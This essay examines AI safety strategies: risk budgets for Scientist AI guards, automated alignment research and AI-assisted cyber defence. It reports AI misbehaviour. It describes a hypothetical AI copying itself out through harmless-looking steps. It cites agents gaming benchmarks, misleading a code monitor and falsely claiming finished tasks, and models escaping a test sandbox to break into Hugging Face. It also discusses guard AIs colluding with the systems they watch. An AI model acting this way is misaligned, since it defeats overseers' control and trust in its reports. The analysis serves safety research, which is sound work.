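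Protective work involves far more than 25 actions. Suppose the threshold for each action is a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. The total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, but after a million actions that sum could reach 1, so the threshold no longer guarantees anything. If every action carried the full permitted risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent. A thousand AI agents that each take a thousand actions a day would reach a million actions on the first day and about 1.8 billion in five years. To hold the five-year risk to 1 per cent, the threshold would have to be about 5.5 in a trillion. It would take about 550 billion actions without a disaster to confirm, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk per action is that low.

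A budget works better than a fixed threshold. The operators set a limit on the total risk for the five years, such as 1 per cent, and the guard deducts the estimated risk of every action it allows. The total risk then stays below 1 per cent however many actions there are, provided that no estimate is lower than the true risk, given everything that has happened so far. Spread evenly, 1 per cent is about 5.5 millionths a day. One action with a risk of one in a million would use almost a fifth of a day's share, so routine jobs such as reading a log must have practically no risk. Somebody also has to do the integration work of deciding which agents may use the budget and how much to save for an emergency.

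### Steps that look harmless

The guard breaks protection into narrow questions, each about one action. But the answers may depend on events months away, and nobody can check a single one-in-a-million estimate in isolation.

Suppose an AI that maintains a data centre creates an account for a contractor. A week later it shortens how long the system keeps its logs, and then it schedules a nightly backup to an outside server. An engineer might reasonably approve each step, but together the steps let the AI copy itself to that server and leave no record.

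A perfect predictor that knew the whole history would detect the rising probability of harm, since it was low before the first step and high after the last. But Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, because its designers want to prevent a hidden plan from building up inside it. Somebody therefore has to choose which earlier actions to include in each question, and the relevant ones may have been taken by a different agent. The analysts in Drexler's tree of services face the same problem.

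The wording of the rule matters too. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the risk of releasing an output with that of withholding it. This suits the five-year task, where waiting can be as dangerous as acting. Their guard withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a fixed amount. If operators apply only this rule, one step at a time, the risk can creep upwards, because each step slightly worsens the baseline against which the next is judged. With a limit of 0.1 per step in natural logarithms, 139 permitted steps could take the risk from one in a million to more than one half. Bengio and colleagues also set a limit for the deployment as a whole, but in their safety argument they assume that an honest predictor behind the guard would stay within it.

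Operators could instead have the guard judge whole plans. An agent would submit its plan for the next month, and the guard would estimate the risk once and then check that each action belonged to the plan. This works for scheduled maintenance. But an agent facing an opponent who reacts would have to keep revising its plan, and the guard would have to judge the whole plan again each time.

### Predicting a strategist without becoming one

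Judging a strategic move accurately may require the same kind of search as finding a good one. In the 2025 proposal's own example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. A guard AI that can recognise a cunning plan may therefore contain most of what it needs to invent one. Yudkowsky raised a similar concern about an AI that plans only for imaginary situations.

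Bengio and colleagues answer that predicting what a planner will do is different from choosing what should happen. Scientist AI does search, but for explanations that make its predictions more accurate. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers, so it gains nothing by steering them. They also give a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

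P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many consistent false reports of safety. If a plot needed 50 such reports, and an untrained predictor had an independent one-in-ten chance of giving each, the share would be 10⁻⁵⁰. But if a single blind spot produced all 50, the share could be as high as one in ten. They argue that *C* is also small, because nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors, but they have not measured it.

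The bound covers plots that arise inside the guard, but a hostile agent could do the coordinating by searching for actions that the guard happens to misjudge. Bengio and colleagues exclude hostile questions and honest mistakes from their argument. They also leave open whether the safety of one predictor carries over to several that interact.

People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how a user could keep asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out its answers and report the results back. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI screen such requests, but they also call for security measures and laws.

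### Narrow systems taught by a general one

A general AI without goals could help to build safer specialists. Bengio and colleagues suggest having it generate training examples from a single field, so that a smaller system learns that field and little else. If developers leave out subjects such as persuasion and hacking, even a specialist with superhuman skill could not escape control by itself. A log reader trained this way would have a protection that one built on a general language model lacks. The method is less suitable for a system that looks for security holes, because that system has to learn about hacking.

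The words "by itself" matter because Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents with a drive to preserve themselves might collude if their skills complement one another, for example if one understands networks and another understands people. They also warn that a narrow agent might find a way to build a more capable version of itself. They conclude that the safest AI is not an agent at all.

### Where nobody installs the guard

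A guard can block only the actions that pass through it. A developer who refuses to install a guard, or a thief with a stolen model, can run an AI without one. Scientist AI could still help investigators, for instance by estimating how likely it is that a data centre's declared work explains its power use, but officials would need the legal authority to act on that estimate.

Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot remove these risks, and they call for regulation and international treaties. They also doubt that friendly AI would be enough once a dangerous system was loose. If that system released an engineered virus, a friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but trials and production could still take months or years. They therefore suggest that defending humanity might require a superintelligent agent, and they would use Scientist AI to study whether anyone can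 build one safely. This concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, although they hope to have a trustworthy research assistant by then.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a full-scale version. He said the monitoring AI had to be at least as smart as the AI it monitors.

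In July 2026, LawZero released the argument for an honest predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test those assumptions. The argument lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's main components. Of the three papers on the idea, only the one from 2024 tests a guard, in the exploding game.

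The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guard that companies could attach to existing models. The 2025 proposal is to build this first version by adapting an existing language model, which has learned by imitating people. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a model may have picked up human-like goals, so the guard likely to be ready first may lack the property meant to make Scientist AI safe.

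## Alignment research as a set of short tasks

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help people find out whether anyone can build more powerful systems safely. OpenAI announced a similar strategy in 2022. Limited AI systems would do alignment research, and their results would help make the next, more capable systems safe before those systems arrived. Yudkowsky considers alignment research a more dangerous assignment for an AI than advanced engineering. The strategy is attractive because much of the research consists of short tasks, such as running an experiment or testing a program, whose results people can check.

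### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed training AI systems until they could do almost all the thinking in alignment research. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote it, thought "narrower" systems would be enough if they matched people's abilities in the relevant fields. They expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people. They also believed evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, so human researchers could gradually move from doing the work to reviewing it. As evidence that AI could help with reviewing, they cited a model that wrote critical comments on its own summaries, which helped people find 50 per cent more flaws.

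They acknowledged that the weakest AI able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Earlier that year, Leike had thought it plausible that a system very similar to the one he wanted would speed up AI development more than it would alignment research, because the daily work in the two fields is so similar.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to pursue this strategy, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to find a way of controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher first, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

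The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised computing power. Fortune also reported that Schulman, Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had left by late August. Kirchner later helped to test the idea at Anthropic. The team broke up over resources and priorities, so its end is weak evidence about whether the strategy could work.

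In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes an automated alignment researcher as one possible "waystation", a milestone that should make the remaining work easier. In his model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. Alignment research widens the safety range. Developers also need to measure the risk and hold back when the frontier gets too close to the limit of that range. Carlsmith wants people to try as hard as possible to use AI labour for all of this, but he doubts that it would help much to bring about a pause in AI development if the main obstacle is political will. He also points out that one careful developer is not enough, since others may have smaller safety ranges. In the five-year task, even excellent alignment research protects people only from the systems whose developers use it.

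### Which research people can grade

Experiments with a measurable result are the easiest research to hand over to narrow AI systems. If researchers want a model to comply with fewer harmful requests, they can count how often it complies before and after a change. Code is nearly as easy to check, because someone can run it. Researchers can confirm a reported bug by reproducing it, but confirming that a program has no bugs is harder. Conceptual work is much harder to grade. It includes deciding what an experiment reveals about a future model, which line of research deserves another year, and whether the evidence justifies releasing a system.

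In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts agree on whether the answer to a crisp task is right. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but its answer may still be easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, though few people could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity.

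Physicists could correct that mistake because the experiments that exposed it were harmless. If researchers wrongly conclude that an AI is safe, they may not discover the error until after they have released the AI. Tasks that seem well defined also require judgement. For example, an AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the results.

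A safety assessment can be wrong even when every piece of research behind it is right. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that the next model is not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. A reviewer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not. If the ten results are independent, they lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But if they all rely on the same doubtful theory of how AI models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would lower the probability only to 33 per cent. Someone who checks the papers one at a time won't notice whether the results are independent.

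Decomposition may not solve this problem. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions helps if each is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question how often this is true. Experts could easily disagree about a smaller question, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the real one. Existing methods, including debate and amplification, also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. An AI could pick out the few papers that matter most, but people would then have to trust its choice.

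Bowkis and colleagues suggest making part of this integration work a scored task. An AI would condense a large body of research into a few new results, and its score would depend on how well a second AI could predict the original conclusions from those results. People would have far less to read. However, a summary could score well by reproducing a mistake shared by all the original papers.

They also expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. AI systems also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name the file for a test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

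### Ten failures, each with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI on research that people can easily grade. They chose ten known failures, including deception, power-seeking, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, they picked a small open model and three to five benchmarks (standard scored tests).

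Five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to retrain the model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent then started a fresh session with only its written notes. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

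For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at college-level knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

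For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke it. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

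Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, whereas the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' lead.

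In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the researchers' ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, so once people had defined the problem and the score, the agents could decide for themselves what to try next.

Gillen and Barnett objected to splitting research into short pieces because they expected an assistant that lost its memory after every piece to spend all its time catching up. The agents here worked in fresh sessions, and written notes were enough for steady progress. In tests on sycophancy, removing the forum where the agents shared results lowered the score from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, and removing the survey of earlier research lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents could catch up unusually easily because a leaderboard showed them which methods had worked best.

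The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to mislead the AI that approved its code. Chen and colleagues reported none of the methods from these attempts as successes. However, they used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to confirm the cheating, so the checker may have shared the agents' blind spots. They note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

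Ten separate repairs can't simply be combined into one safe model, because a repair for one failure can make another worse. In a further experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. The early Opus was slightly more capable than Sonnet (158 against 156 on an index of AI ability). After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent in simulated audits, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audits covered only these ten failures, so they could have missed a new problem caused by a repair.

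### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 research tasks that no program could score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model normally receives. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra chips for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

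They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering well, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But they gave up on good ideas after weak tests on small, handpicked or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then, with 110 hours left, began arguing that no such method could work.

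Deciding when to abandon an approach is integration work. The agents ran the individual experiments competently, but a hasty decision on the first day reduced the value of all their later work.

A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the papers, rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of starting again. This suggests that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, and developers could use such judgements for training. But because both papers were poor, nobody knows whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

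Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and the model failed in much the same way. Further tests with newer models are planned.

Claude Opus 4.8 therefore succeeded at one kind of research and failed at another. This may be partly because a top conference sets a higher standard than a benchmark for a small model. The more important difference is probably that Chen and colleagues' agents received a trustworthy score after every attempt, so they didn't have to judge for themselves whether an approach was promising.

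### Who chose the problems and combined the results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its staff use such agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. They are especially good at finding faults in the company's research software. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

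Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include much conceptual work. People set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text the agents produce, but this is a poor measure of its importance, since a decision that redirects a year's work may take one sentence.

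| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues | OpenAI's research intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | The researchers | Researchers from the original papers | OpenAI's staff |
| Who judged the work? | A program, using benchmarks the researchers chose | Researchers from the original papers | OpenAI's staff, with an AI to measure success rates |
| Who decided what to try next? | The agents, guided by scores | The agents, with AI reviews | Staff and agents together |
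| Who combined the results? | A leaderboard and a selection rule set by the researchers | The agents | Mostly OpenAI's staff |
| What was the outcome? | Improvement on all ten failures | Two rejected papers | Rising success rates, with frequent human help |

In all three cases, people chose the problem. Only the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to draw a conclusion from their results without a score or regular human help, and they did it badly. This shows that success on scored tasks is weak evidence of the ability to direct research, though a poor result on two papers cannot show that AI will remain bad at drawing such conclusions.

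Chen and colleagues took their scores from existing benchmarks for deception and other well-known failures, which were the product of years of human work. They point out that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each attempt to fix them slow and expensive. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

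### An AI trusted with a year's research

A participant in a 2025 online debate argued that people need an AI they can trust with machine-learning research tasks lasting about a year, and don't need to know how to align an AI vastly smarter than themselves. That AI could build a slightly more capable and equally trustworthy successor, which could build the next, and so on. Each system would face only a small increase in difficulty. More capable systems would produce work that is harder to check, but they would also do more of the checking.

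On this view, the main danger comes at the beginning. The first AI able to match human researchers might behave well on the tasks people grade closely and scheme on similar tasks where it expects less scrutiny. The participant thought the evidence on this was too messy to justify much confidence either way. He added that AI systems that rarely scheme tend to report one another, so monitoring could catch most cases. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 is a small example of one step in alignment research, though people chose the ten failures and designed the audits.

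His opponent replied that an AI that could be trusted to do a year of research would already be most of the solution. Models still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour, although a program could at least check whether they had altered the tests. Bowkis and colleagues give more recent figures from the developers' reports. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. Nobody has a comparable automatic check for a claim that a new training method will make the next model more honest.

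Small risks could also accumulate. If alignment has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each step, it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten steps and about a 49 per cent chance of surviving 35. The opponent also doubted that the steps would resemble one another. A technique that stops a model from inventing facts may do nothing about sycophancy, and later systems may have problems that earlier ones never had. He compared this with computer security, where engineers fix old vulnerabilities while new features create others.

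A year of research is a long-horizon task, so this argument relies on trusting the AI more than on keeping its tasks narrow. People could instead try to split the year's work, about 2,000 hours, into 250 tasks of eight hours each. If they had to intervene in half of the tasks, roughly as OpenAI's figures suggest, they would intervene about 125 times a year, or every other working day. That is manageable for one project, but a company running thousands of them would have to hand many of the interventions to AI.

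A person who reviewed all 250 tasks might still not be able to tell whether the research was worth doing. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise, because it means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. A reviewer can quickly confirm that an experiment ran correctly, but may not learn whether it was a mistake to spend a year on the technique until someone tries it on a much more capable model.

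Rewarding an adviser for each step, as in Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar plan, would face the same difficulty, because someone would have to recognise a good direction. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well an AI chooses research directions by testing it on completed projects it has not seen. Researchers would give it the notes and code from partway through a project and compare its next steps with the original team's. This could show whether an AI steers ordinary research well, but there are no completed projects on aligning systems more capable than people.

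## Cyber defence by people with short-horizon AI

A security engineer can often learn within an hour whether a patch stops an attack, while it may take years to learn whether a line of alignment research was worth pursuing. Cyber defence is therefore a part of the five-year task where people can already measure what narrow AI work achieves. Barak and Edelman also used it as an example in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), which argued that people with short-term AI could hold their own against an AI with long-term goals.

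### Two firms and a weather forecast

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals, much as narrow tasks differ from long-horizon ones. Designing a bridge or winning a game of chess is a short-term goal, and making a country richer over a generation is a long-term one. They accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that this AI would face people with powerful short-term AI, and could take control only if, in several key fields, AI with long-term goals were far more useful than any other kind.

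Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because the world is close to chaotic, so small errors in a forecast grow quickly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. They expect the same of business and politics, where results depend on many people who are hard to predict, so that beyond some point in the future even the cleverest planner does no better than a rule of thumb.

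Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this will raise the firm's market share, which the managers can then measure. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies succeed outside games, so they expect AI to be much more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive.

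They also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the average.

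Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay. He replied that there are many kinds of mental ability, which are only modestly correlated, that experience matters a great deal, and that companies don't always pick the best person. He thought the high pay and above-average scores of chief executives suggest, if anything, that ability has large effects. A simple calculation supports him. If test scores and success as a leader both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, leaders who are three standard deviations above average in success will average 3*r* standard deviations above the mean on the test. A score of 0.85 therefore fits a correlation of about 0.28, which is modest but real. The Swedish data also contain no one with abilities far beyond the human range.

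The argument from chaos is stronger, but chaos limits forecasting more than it limits the ability to respond to events. A sailor who can't predict next week's wind can still reach port by adjusting the sails. An AI that noticed every change within seconds could have an advantage without seeing any further ahead than its opponents. One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that beats people, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy.

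Their other reasons concern training. If every step of a task has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps, so an AI rewarded only at the end has little to learn from. They therefore expected developers to train most AI on short tasks. Time horizons have grown rapidly since 2022, which suggests that this obstacle was smaller than it looked then.

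They also expected short-term training to produce short-term behaviour. GPT-3 learned to predict one token at a time. If it were optimising its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" over and over, scoring badly at first but well once the next "blah" became easy to predict. It doesn't do this. This is good evidence about GPT-3, but Christiano's two routes from short-term training to long-term goals would apply mainly to systems that understand how people train and test them.

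### Whose side the defenders' AI is on

People control bad actors through prevention (such as locks), deterrence (such as prison) and teaching children good values. Barak and Edelman think AI safety research has concentrated on the AI equivalent of teaching values and neglected prevention. They suggest that people could use short-term AI to make far more software provably secure and to monitor other systems. This work would also protect against human criminals, so it would be worth doing even if no AI ever tried to take over.

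Christiano thought Barak and Edelman greatly underestimated the difficulty. If AI becomes superhuman at short tasks, people will need AI to contain other AI. If alignment problems are widespread by then, the AI systems that guard people may join the ones they are supposed to stop. Human societies can rely on police because most people have something to lose when order breaks down. In the future Barak and Edelman describe, AI systems would do almost all the work, and many of those systems might not care what happened to people.

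An incident in July 2026 showed that a defender's AI can attack outsiders while pursuing only a short-term goal, in this case a test score. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to defenders, and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (2026) reports that the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the benchmark's solutions. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI took days to discover this.

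Formal verification, the form of prevention that Barak and Edelman single out, makes the AI's loyalty less important. Engineers write a specification, such as "no program can read another program's memory". An AI then writes a mathematical proof that the software always meets the specification, and a small, simple program checks every line of the proof. An AI that sided with the attackers could refuse to write the proof, but a sound checker would reject a false one.

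Someone still has to write a correct specification, which the engineers of Mars Polar Lander failed to do. The large projects of 2025 and 2026 mostly used the more familiar method of finding and patching flaws one at a time.

### A contest without human help

Finding a software flaw, proving that it is real and patching it are separate narrow tasks, and a computer can check much of the work in each. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test how much of this work AI could do by itself. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

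The systems proved that a flaw was real by producing an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing it. To patch the flaw, the systems repeated a cycle of writing a fix and testing it (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). A typical test checked whether the program still compiled, whether the harmful input still made it misbehave, and whether it passed its developers' own tests.

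DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the AI systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. In the final, they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. According to CyberScoop, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C programs.

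The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, split the work into well-defined subtasks and gave them to mid-priced language models, because its engineers believed that good decomposition made the most powerful models unnecessary. Their second place is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they were right, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to whether the systems kept running. Trail of Bits' system gained few points after the third of seven phases, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system stopped when the computer that distributed its tasks ran out of memory.

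Both failures happened in the parts of the systems that connected the components. The contest also scored integration directly. A system could gain up to seven points for correctly grouping its findings about one flaw, and lose up to seven for grouping them wrongly, because sorting out a muddled report takes developers the most time.

The organisers did the rest of the integration work. They chose which software mattered, set the deadline, and supplied small test programs that let the systems feed inputs to the software. They didn't score the five projects that lacked them. No opponent attacked the software while the systems repaired it.

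### Thousands of flaws and a few hundred fixes

Companies soon moved from contests to software in everyday use. Google's Big Sleep agent had already found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

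Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, human experts had checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. But of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to the projects, only 75 had a patch. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

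Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since the projects were still early in the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, but few followed, according to Anthropic's public records. The figures for May come from Anthropic and Openwall (2026), and the later figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). All the figures cover flaws of every severity in open-source software.

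| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws found | Flaws recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added about 215 findings a day and recorded one fix every three or four days. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, openly criticises the project, but its research suggests that Anthropic's records miss some fixes. It traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic lists as fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures from the start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found it odd that almost nothing had a patch, and complained that Anthropic published too little detail for others to check its claims.

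The quality of the reports is also in dispute. According to Anthropic's records, 94 per cent of checked findings are real. But the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to judge the other nine. Each wrong report takes time that someone could have spent repairing a real flaw.

Companies that repair their own code have been much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a less powerful model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The difference suggests that writing patches is not the main obstacle. A company can order its engineers to install a fix, but an outsider who reports a flaw to a volunteer has to wait until the volunteer finds time to read the report, decides to trust it and acts on it.

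If maintainers can't keep up, they will be tempted to let AI check and approve the patches too. A patch can pass every test and still contain a new flaw that its writer added deliberately, which is the kind of betrayal Christiano feared.

### One skill for attack and defence

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI released in November to selected members. Researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, although several generations of AI had already helped secure the browser. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI reported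 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers with proposed patches. Most of these figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders have verified few of them.

The Firefox result is good news for Firefox users, but it also shows that a clean scan by this year's best model is weak evidence that software is secure against next year's best model. Repairing most of the flaws may not be enough. If defenders have patched 95 per cent of the flaws in a program and an attacker finds 20 of the flaws at random, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of those 20 is unpatched.

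Attackers benefit from the same progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 succeeded 27 per cent of the time in practice hacking contests and the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76 per cent (Swiss IT Magazine, *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*). The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, Critical. The rating means that the model can, under the right circumstances, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (TechRadar, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

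An AI that could repair software but not attack it would be safer to give to defenders, but it would suit only some of their work. Writing a proof, installing an update or removing an employee's unnecessary access requires little skill at attack. In DARPA's contest, a system could prove that a flaw was real just by crashing the program, whereas an attacker also has to control what the program does next. But a maintainer with hundreds of reports needs to know which flaws an attacker could use, and the surest way to find out is to build the attack.

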